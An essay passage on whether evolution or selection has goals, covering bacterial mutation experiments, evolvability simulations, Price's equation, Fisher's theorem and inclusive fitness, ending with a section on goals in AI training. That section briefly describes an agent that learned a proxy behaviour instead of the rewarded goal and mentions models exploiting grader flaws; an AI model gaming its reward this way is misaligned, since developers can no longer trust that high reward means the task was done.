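If immunity is acquired, the survivors are a random sample of each culture, and their numbers should follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance, a measure of spread, equals the mean. If resistance comes from earlier mutations, a bacterium that mutates just before the virus arrives counts as one survivor, but one that mutates ten generations earlier has 1,024 resistant descendants. Early mutations are rare because the culture is still small. Most cultures should therefore have few survivors and an occasional one should have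 a great many, making the variance far larger than the mean.

Luria started each culture with only 50 to 500 bacteria, so that it was unlikely to begin with a virus-resistant one. When the cultures had finished growing, he spread bacteria from them on plates covered with virus and counted the colonies. To check the method, he also took repeated samples from a single culture, where the counts should vary only through random sampling.

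| What Luria compared | Mean number of resistant bacteria | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from one culture, first test | 16.7 | 15 |
| Samples from one culture, second test | 51.4 | 27 |
| Samples from one culture, third test | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| 87 separate cultures | 28.6 | 6,431 |

Among the separate cultures, the variance in the number of resistant bacteria was about 225 times the mean. Twenty-nine cultures had no resistant bacteria, while four had more than 200. If every bacterium had had the same chance of surviving, fewer than one culture in a trillion would have had no survivors.

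Luria and Delbruck also used the 29 empty cultures to estimate the mutation rate. If a culture has *m* mutations on average, the chance that it has none is e⁻ᵐ. A third of the cultures had none, so *m* was about 1.1. Each culture contained about 240 million bacteria, and they calculated a rate of roughly three mutations to resistance per billion bacteria in each cycle of division.

Luria and Delbruck took this as proof that resistance to this virus arose independently of the virus, but left open whether the same was true of other traits. From this work and a later experiment by Joshua and Esther Lederberg, Roth and Andersson (2004), in *Adaptive Mutation*, likewise conclude only that some mutants arise before the selection that reveals them. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, add that another strain of bacteria might have given results that were harder to interpret. Many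 bacteria can insert pieces of a virus's DNA into their own genomes and pass on the resulting immunity, which is much closer to the explanation that Luria and Delbruck rejected.

### The dispute over directed mutation

Starvation gives bacteria more time to respond than a virus that kills quickly. In 1988 John Cairns and colleagues described bacteria that seemed to produce the mutation they needed while starving. The researchers put bacteria that could not digest lactose on plates where lactose was the only source of energy.

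In the version that biologists have studied most, the bacteria's gene for digesting lactose is out of frame. Cells read a gene in groups of three letters, so adding or removing a single letter garbles everything after it. A second such change can restore the gene. *Selective Inbreeding* (Nguyen, Maisnier-Patin and colleagues, 2019) describes about 50 colonies of restored bacteria accumulating over five days, above a layer of cells that are not growing. If all the mutants had existed from the start, the colonies should have appeared at about the same time.

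Cairns and colleagues speculated that lactose itself caused the mutations that let bacteria digest it. According to *Is evolution Darwinian or/and Lamarckian?*, more thorough work, some of it by Cairns himself, showed that this was wrong. The bacteria also acquired many mutations that did not help them (*In Times of Stress, Mutate Early and Often*, 2004), which we would not expect if lactose caused only the mutation they needed.

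Biologists still disagree about why the colonies keep appearing. Some think starvation raises the mutation rate. *What is mutation?* defends this view and describes similar responses to stress in organisms from bacteria to humans. Others think selection can produce the same pattern without a higher rate, as Maisnier-Patin and Roth (2015) argue in *The Origin of Mutants Under Selection*. The faulty gene still works slightly, so a cell with extra copies of it can grow slowly on lactose, and each extra copy is another place where the restoring mutation can happen. Hastings, Slack and colleagues (2004), in *Adaptive Amplification and Point Mutation Are Independent Mechanisms*, report that some of the successful bacteria had a restored gene while others had more than 20 times the usual number of faulty copies, and they treat these as separate responses to stress.

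Neither explanation in this disagreement implies that lineages have foresight. *Death and population dynamics affect mutation rate estimates and evolvability under stress* notes that, on both explanations, mutations occur independently of their effect on fitness. A higher mutation rate under stress would therefore produce more mutations without favouring the helpful ones.

### Simulated populations that prepare for new environments

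These experiments support the claim that need does not cause mutations. They provide less evidence about whether a lineage's history can make useful mutations more likely. Environmental changes often recur, so a lineage might come to produce the kinds of variation that suited earlier ones.

Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, tested this with simulated populations of 5,000 logic circuits. Each circuit had four inputs, one output, up to 12 simple gates and a 104-bit "genome" that determined its wiring. A circuit's fitness was the share of the 16 possible inputs for which its output was correct. One target was to output "yes" if the first two inputs differed or the last two differed. Every 20 generations, the researchers could switch the target to a closely related one, such as outputting "yes" if the first two inputs matched or the last two differed. They compared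 these populations with others whose target stayed fixed for 100,000 generations.

After a few thousand generations, the populations with changing targets could often adapt to a switch in a single generation, with only one or two mutations. The other populations took about a dozen times as many generations to adapt to a new target and needed about five times as many mutations. The circuits that evolved under changing targets had separate parts for separate tasks, and one mutation at certain positions in the genome could convert a whole part from detecting a difference to detecting a match.

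This could be no more than a memory of old targets, so Parter and colleagues also tried targets that neither kind of population had met. They mixed the two kinds in equal numbers and let them compete:

- When the new target combined familiar parts in a new way, descendants of the circuits with changing targets took over in about 75% of runs.
- When one part of the target was unfamiliar, they took over in about 70%.
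- When the target was random, each kind was equally likely to win.

Simulated RNA molecules, which had to fold into particular shapes, gave weaker results. Those that had evolved under changing targets won about 68% of contests over new combinations of familiar parts, but had no significant advantage when a part was unfamiliar. Flexibility also had a drawback in the circuits, which usually had more gates than they needed. When the target stopped changing and selection even slightly favoured smaller circuits, the flexibility declined within a few tens of generations.

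In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) asked when selection would produce such readiness and when it would only preserve what had worked before. They simulated a network of genes that influence one another as a body develops. The possible targets were eight insect-like bodies. Each had four parts, such as wings and antennae, and each part could take two forms. They used only three of the eight bodies as targets while the network evolved, then started it from random conditions and recorded which bodies it tended to produce.

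The result depended on how quickly the target changed. When it switched every two generations, the network converged on a single compromise body that matched none of the three targets. When it switched every four million generations, the network produced only the first target. At about 40,000 generations, it produced all three targets, and occasionally three other bodies that selection had never favoured. No rate of switching made it produce all eight.

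Kouvaris and colleagues compare this to over-fitting, in which a learning system memorises its examples and does badly on new ones. Programmers often reduce over-fitting by penalising complicated models. The researchers did the same by penalising each connection between genes, and the network then produced all eight bodies. The penalty removed connections that reflected accidents of the three examples, such as two parts happening to appear together, and left those that held each part together. When the penalty was too strong, the network learned nothing.

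The network never received any information about the five bodies it had not encountered, and a mutation spread only if it increased fitness at the time. Kouvaris and colleagues say that selection can "anticipate" new conditions, but they put the word in quotation marks and explain that learning systems do not see into the future either. Such systems predict successfully when the future shares a structure with the past. In both studies, the programmers made sure that it did. The simulations therefore show that selection can prepare a population for new conditions, but not how often it does so in nature.

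### Three years of switching

*Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) reported a similar effect in living bacteria. The experiment used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, in which Rainey had earlier studied mat-makers and the non-makers that biologists called cheats. Each type creates conditions that favour the other. Mats give the non-makers a place to live, and non-makers use up the oxygen in the broth, which favours cells that can form a mat at the surface.

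The procedure was as follows:

1. The researchers started a tube of broth with one type of mat-making bacterium and left it for six days.
2. They spread a sample on a plate and looked for colonies of non-makers. If they found any, they used one colony to start a fresh tube.
3. After three days they looked for mat-makers in the same way, and then repeated the cycle.
4. If a lineage failed to produce the required type, they declared it extinct and replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage.

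Because each tube started from a single colony, the other type had to arise by a new mutation every time. Within a tube, selection favoured cells that grew well, but between tubes it favoured lineages that could produce the next type in time.

The researchers ran four groups of eight lineages. One group died out at the 48th switch. In two others, the winning lineages had lost the use of a DNA repair gene. This raised their mutation rates across the whole genome 300-fold and 350-fold, so they simply had more chances of producing a useful mutation.

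The remaining group's general mutation rate did not change over its 80 switches, but one gene came to account for 306 of 520 switches between types. In 186 of these, the bacteria had gained or lost a copy of a seven-letter sequence, GGTGCCC, near the start of the gene. An extra copy puts the gene out of frame, which turns the cell into a mat-maker, and losing the copy turns it back. Repeated sequences make the copying machinery more likely to slip, so bacteria with more copies switch more easily.

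| Bacteria | Rate of frame-shifting mutations in this gene, compared with the original strain |
|---|---|
| Common ancestor of the final lineages, with no extra copy | 3 times |
| With one extra copy | about 450 times |
| With five extra copies | more than 10,000 times |

As these mutations became common, the share of lineages that died at each switch fell from 26% to 10%. The researchers then gave 32 lineages that started with one extra copy a harder test, with only one day for each switch and populations 30 times smaller. All the lineages that made their first switch by losing the extra copy died at the next one. Those that gained more copies did better, and after ten switches the survivors had eight extra copies on average.

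No step required foresight. Some early mutations damaged the gene's product, and later ones compensated by making the cell read the gene more often, eventually about 30 times as often as in the original strain. Each of these changes helped the cells at the time by producing the type that did well in that tube. But frequent reading also made the seven-letter sequence more likely to duplicate, which proved useful only later, when some lineages survived and others did not.

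Barnett and colleagues call natural selection blind and write that mutation in the successful lineage "appears to anticipate" environmental change. A press release from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, *Insights into Evolutionary Dynamics*, goes further and presents the results as a challenge to the view that evolution operates without foresight. The paper's wording is better, because nothing in the experiment suggests that the gene mutates because a switch is coming. The gene slips at a high rate whether or not the conditions are about to change, and would continue to do so for a while if the researchers stopped alternating them. It produces useful mutations more often than chance would, but it does not respond to changes in the conditions.

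Barnett and colleagues admit that they contrived the strict competition between lineages and that such conditions are probably uncommon in nature. However, disease-causing bacteria have similar repeats in genes that affect their interactions with a host. The host's immune system attacks these bacteria repeatedly, and few may survive each attack or pass to the next host, so their lineages may face comparable selection.

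The experiment also involved a history of selection among lineages, which the rails lacked. The repeats spread partly because lineages with them replaced lineages without them. On the selected-effect account, rapid switching can therefore be a function of the repeats that benefits the whole lineage. This does not imply that the lineage has a goal, since a heart has a function but no goals of its own.

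### Whether organisms or lineages steer their own evolution

In *Active causation and the origin of meaning*, van Hateren (2013) agrees that the basic Darwinian process has no goals, but argues that a small addition creates real ones. In his model, organisms estimate their own fitness and mutate more when the estimate is low. The mutations have no preferred direction, but lineages move quickly away from types that are doing badly and stay longer near types that are doing well. In 100 simulated contests, populations that adjusted their mutation rates this way gradually drove populations with fixed rates toward extinction.

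Some bacteria find food in a similar way. They cannot steer straight toward it, but they change direction at random more often when conditions are getting worse. Van Hateren's model comes closer than the slipping gene to what understanding a goal requires, because the estimate is an inner state that can be wrong and that affects what happens next. But the estimate represents how well the organism is doing now, not an outcome for the lineage to reach. High fitness is at most an implicit goal, and each organism has its own estimate.

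The evidence from real cells is also limited. Stress raises mutation rates in many cells, but some biologists have argued that this may be an unavoidable by-product of repairing damaged DNA. If so, the cells are not using an estimate of their fitness to control mutation.

*Was the Watchmaker Blind?* (Noble and Noble, 2017) gives a stronger example of controlled mutation. When an unfamiliar microbe enters the body, certain immune cells mutate their antibody genes at up to a million times the normal rate. The mutations are random, but the cells largely confine them to the part of the antibody that has to fit the microbe. Cells whose antibodies fit then multiply, and others die. Noble and Noble call the process goal-directed because it detects a problem, varies only what needs to change and responds to success.

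That is a reasonable description on a behavioural view of goals, and it shows that random mutation can be part of a directed process. But the process protects one body, and an animal does not pass most of these changes to its offspring. Noble and Noble also argue that organisms partly direct the evolution of their populations, while accepting that evolution may have no foresight and needs no long-term goal. Their example is therefore evidence that organisms have goals, but it provides little evidence about whether lineages do.

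Turner (2022) makes the boldest claim, arguing in *Do Species Want to Evolve?* that lineages strive and in some sense "want" to evolve. Living things actively keep their internal conditions steady, which biologists call homeostasis. Turner adds that organisms pass on not only DNA but also chemical marks that affect how genes work and surroundings that earlier generations have altered. He thinks lineages can therefore remember and build on the adjustments their members make. He also argues that Darwinism has no coherent theory of adaptation because it explains well-adapted organisms by the selection of genes for being well adapted, which he considers circular.

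The charge of circularity does not apply to the *Pseudomonas* experiment, because the researchers identified the mutations, measured their effects and showed why lineages with the repeats survived more often. Homeostasis is also a poor model for wanting to evolve, because it keeps conditions the same. A lineage might change because its members try to stay warm or fed, but wanting to stay warm is different from wanting one's descendants to have thicker fur. Turner would need evidence that a lineage has a state concerning its own future form, but inherited chemical marks are again records of past events.

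### A "no teleology condition"

The usual definition of natural selection requires only variation, inheritance and differences in fitness. Pigeon breeding also meets these three requirements, so a 2024 proposal to add a "no teleology condition" has some appeal.

It is harder to say exactly what such a condition should exclude, but it would be better to exclude only processes in which something represents a future outcome and steers variation or survival toward it. A condition that excluded every case in which a lineage's history makes useful mutations more likely would exclude the evolution of disease-causing bacteria with repeats in their genes, although ordinary selection could have produced those repeats. Under the narrower condition, the *Pseudomonas* experiment would be a mixed case, because the researchers decided which type each lineage had to produce next but did not choose the gene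 or the seven-letter repeat.

No wording of the condition can show that evolution has no goals. If biologists found a lineage that steered toward an outcome it represented, the condition would only prevent them from calling the whole process natural selection. McShea found the same difficulty in Pittendrigh's and Mayr's definitions.

### Expectations about recurring conditions

The simulations and the *Pseudomonas* experiment show that selection can store something like an expectation in a lineage. Bacteria with many repeats are prepared for conditions to alternate, and do comparatively badly if conditions stay the same. On Shea's account of genetic representation, one could argue that the repeats represent this alternation, since they are more common where conditions alternate, and they spread because of it. This argument is weakest on the consumer, the system that is supposed to respond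 to the representation. The copying machinery slips on repeated DNA for physical reasons, and it is doubtful that slipping more often is a response it evolved to make.

Even if the repeats do represent alternating conditions, they would be an expectation rather than a goal. To have a goal in the sense that requires understanding, the lineage would have to represent an outcome as something to reach and use that representation to steer toward it. Nothing in the bacteria compares their present type with the one the researchers will require next. In the simulations, the researchers' program compares each circuit with a target, but the circuits contain no copy of the target.

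The expectation also has to come from the lineage's past. Parter's circuits had no advantage when the target was random, and the bacteria became good at switching only after their ancestors had switched many times. The rails of Aldabra probably could not have built up a similar readiness to lose flight, because birds that lose flight on a remote island cannot return to the mainland and pass that readiness on to the next colonists.

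## Which goal evolution would have, and whether selection maximises anything

Anyone who says evolution has a goal should be able to name it. The main candidates are the survival of the lineage, the average fitness of its members, each organism's inclusive fitness (which also counts its effects on relatives), the spread of particular genes, and a close fit between organisms and their surroundings. These goals can conflict because a trait that helps a gene or an organism may harm the lineage.

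### Survival of the lineage

Many biologists in the first half of the twentieth century assumed that selection works for the good of the species, a view that Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, calls woolly thinking. Experiments with the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* show that selection can work against the good of the species.

When these bacteria starve, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound. A small minority turn into spores, and the others die or remain ordinary cells. Schaal, Manhes and Velicer (2024), in *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, describe "cheater" strains that form few or no spores when grown alone. When mixed with normal bacteria, however, these strains turn a larger share of their cells into spores than the normal bacteria do.

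Fiegna and Velicer (2003), in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, put mixtures of cheats and normal bacteria through several cycles of starvation and regrowth. Some cheats persisted, but others drove their whole populations extinct, including themselves. Cheats outcompete normal cells while normal cells are plentiful, but as the cheats take over, too few cells remain that can form spores without help.

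The researchers made these mixtures in a laboratory, and cheating depends on conditions. Schaal and colleagues found that the cheats' advantage generally shrank or vanished if either strain had grown with little food beforehand. But populations can destroy themselves even without cheats. Fiegna and Velicer (2005), in *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, paired nine natural strains that all formed spores well on their own. In most pairs the strains harmed each other, and some populations died out.

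Survival could still be the goal of a process that ends in extinction, just as a salmon that dies on the way upstream was still heading for its stream. The direction of change is better evidence. Selection kept favouring the cheats as they brought the population closer to extinction, and nothing reliably pushed the population back toward safety. MIT News' *Cheaters lessen colony survival under stress in yeast experiment* describes a similar pattern. Yeast cells that eat sugar released by others without helping to produce it soon outnumber the producers and leave the colony less likely to survive stress.

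Selection does sometimes favour restraint, especially when relatives live together. Rankin, Bargum and Kokko (2007), in *The Tragedy of the Commons in Evolutionary Biology*, leave open how often populations avoid destroying themselves. We see only the lineages that have lasted, which can make survival look more like a goal than it is.

### The Price equation

Average fitness is a more precise candidate, but to assess it we have to separate the effect of selection from other changes. George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, published an equation for this in 1970. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it in a simple form:

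- change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is the value of a trait in each parent, such as bill depth. A parent's relative fitness, w, is its number of offspring divided by the average number. Δz is the offspring's trait value minus the parent's, and E means the average over all parents.

The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the selection term. It is positive if parents with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring and negative if they tend to leave fewer. E(wΔz) is the transmission term, which covers every change that comes from offspring differing from their parents.

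Suppose three finches have bills 8, 9 and 10 millimetres deep, with relative fitnesses of 1.5, 1 and 0.5. For simplicity, each young bird has one parent. The covariance between relative fitness and bill depth is the average of fitness × depth minus the average depth, or (12 + 9 + 5) ÷ 3 − 9 = −0.33 millimetres. If better food gives every young bird a bill 0.1 millimetres deeper than its parent's, the transmission term is +0.1 millimetres. The average bill therefore becomes 0.23 millimetres shallower, even though each young bird has a deeper bill than its parent.

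The equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it describes any such change but does not predict what will happen next.

### Fisher's fundamental theorem

The geneticist and statistician Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection in 1930. Price's equation gives a short derivation of it. If the trait z is fitness, measured as number of offspring, the selection term becomes the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness. A variance can't be negative, so this term can never lower mean fitness.

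In a sexual species, offspring inherit only part of what made their parents successful. Fisher therefore used the additive genetic variance, the part of the variation in fitness that we can account for by giving each gene a fixed average effect and adding the effects up. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, gives a version for separate generations:

- Fisher's partial change in mean fitness = additive genetic variance in fitness ÷ mean fitness

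Many biologists thought the theorem described the total change. This fitted a picture made popular by the geneticist Sewall Wright, in which selection drives a population up a hill toward a peak of mean fitness. Fisher rejected this reading and had constructed an example in which mean fitness falls.

In 1972 Price showed that the theorem is correct if it describes only part of the change in mean fitness. On this modern reading, that part is the change that would occur if genes became more or less common while their average effects on fitness stayed the same. In reality those effects often change too, and mean fitness can then fall.

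### How selection can lower mean fitness

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of cooperation, provides a simple case. Organisms meet at random in pairs, and each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators leave 3 offspring each, and two defectors leave 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector leaves 5 and the cooperator none. Offspring behave like their parents. If x is the share of cooperators, then:

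- a cooperator's fitness = 3x
- a defector's fitness = 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x
- mean fitness = x(3x) + (1 − x)(1 + 4x) = 1 + 3x − x²

A defector always leaves 1 + x more offspring than a cooperator, so defectors spread whatever the mixture. Mean fitness is close to 3 when almost everyone cooperates and falls to 1 when everyone defects. If we start with 90% cooperators, most of the fall takes eight generations:

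| Generation | Cooperators | Cooperator's fitness | Defector's fitness | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.26 | 4.01 | 2.69 |
| 4 | 48% | 1.44 | 2.92 | 2.21 |
| 6 | 16% | 0.48 | 1.64 | 1.45 |
| 8 | 1% | 0.02 | 1.03 | 1.02 |

Fisher's theorem still holds. At the start, the variance in fitness is 0.325, and dividing it by the mean fitness of 2.89 gives a partial change of +0.11. After one generation, the share of cooperators is 84%. If each type still left as many offspring as before, mean fitness would be 3.00. But both types do worse because they meet more defectors, so mean fitness is 2.82.

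Each defector in the final population leaves one offspring, just enough to replace itself. If each left 0.9 instead, the population would eventually die out, as some of the *Myxococcus* populations did.

Rankin and colleagues describe a similar problem in trees. A taller tree gets more light by shading its neighbours, but has to put more resources into its trunk. If every tree grows taller, none gains an advantage, and together they produce less than shorter trees would.

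Mean fitness can fall even when organisms don't affect one another's success. The statistician P. A. P. Moran showed this in 1964 with a model of two genes. As Birch explains, sexual reproduction keeps making new combinations of genes, so a gene that helped a parent may harm its offspring.

Biologists disagree about what Fisher's partial change represents. Gardner attributes it to selection, and the rest of the change in mean fitness to a deteriorating environment, which includes the social environment. Grafen's *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (2020) also attributes the partial change to selection. Birch objects that selection itself often changes the average effects of genes. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) likewise treats it as obvious that the theorem does not capture all of selection's effects on mean fitness.

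Birch's objection is persuasive in the prisoner's dilemma. Selection made defectors more common, which made everyone worse off, and there was no bad weather or harmful mutation to blame. So we shouldn't credit selection with the gain of 0.11 and attribute the larger loss to something else. The partial change is still useful for showing which variants are currently doing better, but it doesn't show that the population is moving towards higher mean fitness.

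### Inclusive fitness

The spread of defectors makes more sense if we look at individuals, since each one does better by defecting. But organisms do not always act to increase the number of their own offspring. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed inclusive fitness as the quantity they appear designed to maximise.

Gardner calculates inclusive fitness by taking an organism's personal fitness and subtracting the effects of other individuals' behaviour. He then adds the effects of the organism's own behaviour on others, each multiplied by the organism's relatedness to the individual affected. Relatedness, r, measures how much more alike two individuals are genetically than random members of the population. It is usually about one half for full siblings.

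Hamilton's rule is that selection favours helping if rB > C, where r is the relatedness between helper and recipient, B is the recipient's gain in fitness, and C is the helper's loss. For example, if an animal gives up one offspring so that a full sibling (r = 0.5) can have three more, its inclusive fitness rises by 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5. Selection favours the behaviour even though the animal's personal fitness falls.

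Gardner prefers inclusive fitness because it counts only effects of the organism's own behaviour. Animals with a gene for helping siblings may leave more offspring than others only because their siblings also have the gene and help them. That would not show that giving help increases the helper's own number of offspring. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* (2019) adds the condition that the effects of different individuals' behaviour simply add up.

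If inclusive fitness is a goal, it is a separate goal for each organism. Two unrelated stags may each try to keep the other from mating. Each would then be trying to raise his own inclusive fitness, and their goals would conflict, like those of two chess players who each want to win.

Gardner also considers when a group can count as an agent. He derives a version of Fisher's theorem for group fitness and finds that it holds only if there is no selection within groups. A Portuguese man-of-war, a colony of genetically near-identical animals that looks like a single jellyfish, roughly meets this condition. The *Myxococcus* mixtures do not, because cheats compete with normal cells. A lineage of rails losing flight doesn't meet it either, because flight disappears through selection among its members, so by Gardner's standard the lineage is not an agent with a goal of its own.

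### Particular genes

If the sperm-killing X chromosome of *Drosophila pseudoobscura* can be said to have the goal of spreading, so can the genes it harms, and there is no reason to treat one's spread rather than the other's as the goal of evolution. Saying that the goal is the spread of whichever genes are fittest makes fitness the goal rather than the spread of any particular gene.

It is also unclear what counts as a single gene. Richard Dawkins treated it as a type with copies in many bodies. Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, prefers to treat it as a physical piece of DNA in one body. He argues that Haig's conflict between maternal and paternal genes makes sense only for physical pieces, because the same type may come from the mother in one animal and from the father in another. On either view, genes would have many competing goals.

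### Adaptation to local conditions

A close fit between organisms and their surroundings is a better candidate, because selection often produces it. A goal can move, as a homing torpedo's target does, so changes in the surroundings are not a serious objection. Fisher thought such changes might cancel out most of the gains. *Host–parasite coevolution* (2022) quotes his suggestion that selection improves organisms about as fast as their environment deteriorates, partly because their enemies evolve too.

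Competition between bacteria creates a harder problem. Some bacteria release a toxin to which they are immune, so they can displace bacteria that lack immunity. Once all the bacteria are immune, those that stop making the toxin save energy and take over. Immunity now wastes energy too, so bacteria without it take over in turn. The toxin-makers can then return, and the cycle begins again.

At each step, selection favours the bacteria that do best among their current neighbours, yet the population returns to its original make-up. Any score that depends only on that make-up, including mean fitness in this case, must also return to its original value, so selection cannot increase it at every step.

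Evolution may have many local goals, such as immunity to toxins while toxin-makers are common, but these don't form a lasting goal. "Adaptation to local conditions" describes what they have in common but doesn't identify which traits will serve them.

### Gardner on optimal traits

Biologists often work out what trait would be best for an organism and compare it with the trait they observe. Gardner argues that this already involves an agent, because a trait can be optimal only for achieving a goal that someone or something has. For example, the best height for a tree may be greater if the agent is the tree than if it is the whole forest.

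Gardner thinks Fisher's theorem identifies the organism as the agent biologists should choose, because the inherited traits of fitter organisms become more common. He does not claim that organisms ever reach their optimum, and he notes that we can tell what a watch was designed to do even when it is broken.

This is a good reason to specify whose interests a model is about. But an optimum requires only a standard of comparison, which need not be anyone's goal. A physicist can calculate which shape gives a soap film the smallest area without supposing that the film is trying to shrink. Gardner himself defends agents on the grounds that they are useful. He compares them to perfectly straight lines and infinitely distant light sources, which help scientists make predictions although nothing in nature matches them. His argument therefore gives more support to the view that talk of goals is a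 useful description than to the view that organisms literally have the goal of maximising fitness.

### Grafen's links between genes and optimal organisms

Alan Grafen has tried to provide a mathematical basis for treating organisms as if they maximised their inclusive fitness. His Formal Darwinism project links changes in gene frequencies to the choices of an ideal agent. Sickle-cell disease shows why this is difficult. In places with malaria, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene have some protection against it, while people with no copies are more vulnerable and people with two develop severe anaemia.

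Suppose people with one copy of the gene have a fitness of 1, people with none have 0.9, and people with two have 0.2. If they mate at random, selection brings the gene to a stable frequency of about 11%. No other frequency would give a higher mean fitness, yet only about 20% of people have the best combination, while 79% have no copy and 1% have two. Selection cannot give everyone the best combination, because if both parents have one copy, their child has a 50% chance of inheriting either two copies or none.

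Birch, in *Fitness maximization*, distinguishes four claims that biologists tend to run together. Each fails in at least one of the examples:

| Claim | Exception |
|---|---|
| Selection reliably raises mean fitness | Defectors spread and mean fitness falls |
| A population is stable only where mean fitness is at a maximum | A population of defectors is stable at the lowest possible mean |
| In a stable population, every organism has the best available traits | Most people lack the best combination of sickle-cell genes |
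| Selection moves populations toward that state | If everyone began with one copy, selection would make this combination less common |

The defectors fit the third claim, because each does the best it can given what the others do. Game theorists call this situation a Nash equilibrium. Treating individuals as maximisers therefore explains some outcomes that look like failures at the level of the population.

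Grafen proved that, in a wide range of models without mutation, all organisms have the best available traits if and only if two conditions hold. The first is that gene frequencies are not expected to change. The second is that selection does not favour any trait in the set of options, whether it is already in the population or could be introduced. Birch points out that the stable sickle-cell population fails the second condition, because selection still favours resistance to malaria. But a population in which everyone has one copy of the sickle-cell gene meets both conditions, even though selection will start to change it as soon as children with two copies or none are born. Grafen admits that the treatment of such cases seems to contain "an element of evasion".

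Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its final one. The sickle-cell population might be at a temporary stop. A new mutation could protect people from malaria without causing anaemia, and selection would then favour it. But that mutation would have to occur, and malaria would have to last long enough for it to spread.

*The inclusive fitness controversy* (2017) makes a similar point about adaptation in general, which depends on a stable environment, how much influence chance has and the genetics of each trait. Birch concludes that biologists can reasonably bet that organisms will be close to their optimum, and use this to generate hypotheses. The bet often succeeds, although no theorem guarantees it.

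### Whether fitness is a target

Some people say that evolution designed humans to maximise inclusive fitness and that humans now ignore this aim. This treats fitness as a target, but one can object that fitness only measures how strongly selection favours something.

Suppose a pigeon breeder allows only her palest birds to breed. Genes for pale feathers leave more copies and so have high fitness. But the breeder wants pale birds, and it would be odd to say she is breeding for fitness, since any colour she chose would have had high fitness. The fitness calculation is the same if hawks catch the dark birds instead.

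In the wild, the trait that selection favours also changes. Dark peppered moths became common in English industrial areas when soot blackened their surroundings, because birds found them harder to see. Pale moths became common again once the air cleared. On this argument, selection favoured dark wings and then pale ones without pursuing a constant goal.

The change of direction doesn't rule out a constant goal, since a thermostat turns the heating on and off to keep a room at one temperature. The idea that fitter moths spread is also useful, because a biologist who knows about soot and birds can use it to predict that pale moths will return.

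But a thermostat's target is easy to specify separately from what the thermostat does, whereas saying that selection leads to more of whatever reproduces best is mostly just defining selection. Some critics of Price's equation have made a similar complaint, comparing it to a footballer's explanation that his team will win by scoring more than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning football needs to know exactly that, because it is the aim of the game.

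This is a fair defence of the equation as a definition of selection, but it does not make fitness a target. Outscoring the other side is an aim in a game only because the players want to win. The equation describes how success changes a population, whether or not anything aims at that success.

### One global goal or many local ones

There is no single quantity that selection always maximises, which counts strongly against a single goal for all of evolution. It does not rule out smaller goals, since a person can want to finish a book and visit a friend without maximising any one quantity.

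McShea's view holds up best, because he attributes goals to particular trends, such as the loss of flight on Aldabra. By his standards of persistence and plasticity, even the population in the prisoner's dilemma seems to have a goal. From any mixture that contains defectors, it moves toward having no cooperators, and if we add cooperators it moves back. On McShea's view, this outcome can still be a goal even though it leaves everyone worse off. To name such goals precisely, he would still have to answer Fodor's question about which effects selection favours.

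If a goal requires an agent that understands it, the mathematics does little to settle whether evolution has one. Even if selection always raised mean fitness, nothing in the process would need to represent higher fitness as an outcome to reach.

The selected-effect account doesn't require selection to maximise anything either. A trait that helps a cheat form spores could have a function even if it lowers mean fitness and later destroys the population. Similarly, if an ostrich's genes carry an instruction, it is to grow calluses in certain places, not to maximise fitness.

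The results matter more to someone who treats goals as useful descriptions. As with the rails of Aldabra, we predict the spread of defectors correctly if we treat each organism as an agent, but not if we treat the whole population as a single agent.

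## Goals in artificial agents and in the processes that train them

A language model, the kind of program behind AI chatbots, contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine what it writes. Developers first train it to predict text. Most then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as writing code. A grader, which may be a person, another model or a program that runs tests, gives each attempt a score called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

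As with evolution, we can ask whether the training process has a goal and whether the agents it produces do, and the answers may differ. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right rather than look for the coin. If the agent had a goal, it was different from the outcome its trainers rewarded.

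### The five views applied to training

| View | Does the training process have a goal? | Does the trained system have one? |
|---|---|---|
| A goal needs an agent that grasps it | Perhaps a limited one, because a grader can hold a standard for each attempt, although people chose that standard. | Only if an inner state represents an outcome and steers the system toward it. |
| A goal is a pattern of behaviour | Yes, to a degree, because training can reach high reward from many different starting weights. | Yes, if it reaches the same outcome by different routes, as when a coding agent tries a second tool after the first fails. |
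| Selection gives things real purposes | It has the purpose its developers built it for, but not one it acquired through selection. | Its parts can have purposes, because training kept them for their effects on reward. |
| Genetic information is a rudimentary understanding | Probably not, because training writes a record into the weights, and producing a record is different from understanding it. | Possibly, if its weights represent what earned reward, much as an ostrich's genes may represent where its skin will rub. |
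| Talk of goals is a useful description | Yes, when treating training as an attempt to raise reward helps engineers predict which flaws in a grader a model will learn to exploit. | Yes, when a goal predicts its behaviour better than a simpler rule does. |

On the first view, training is a better candidate for having a goal than natural selection. A grader may compare each answer with a stored solution, whereas nothing on Daphne Major compared the finches' bills with a preferred size. The stored solution can be wrong, and the comparison affects what happens next. Arguably, though, the goal belongs to the developers, as the arrow's goal belongs to the archer. An ordinary grader also checks only the current answer and has no representation of the finished model, so at most the process has the goal of getting each answer right.

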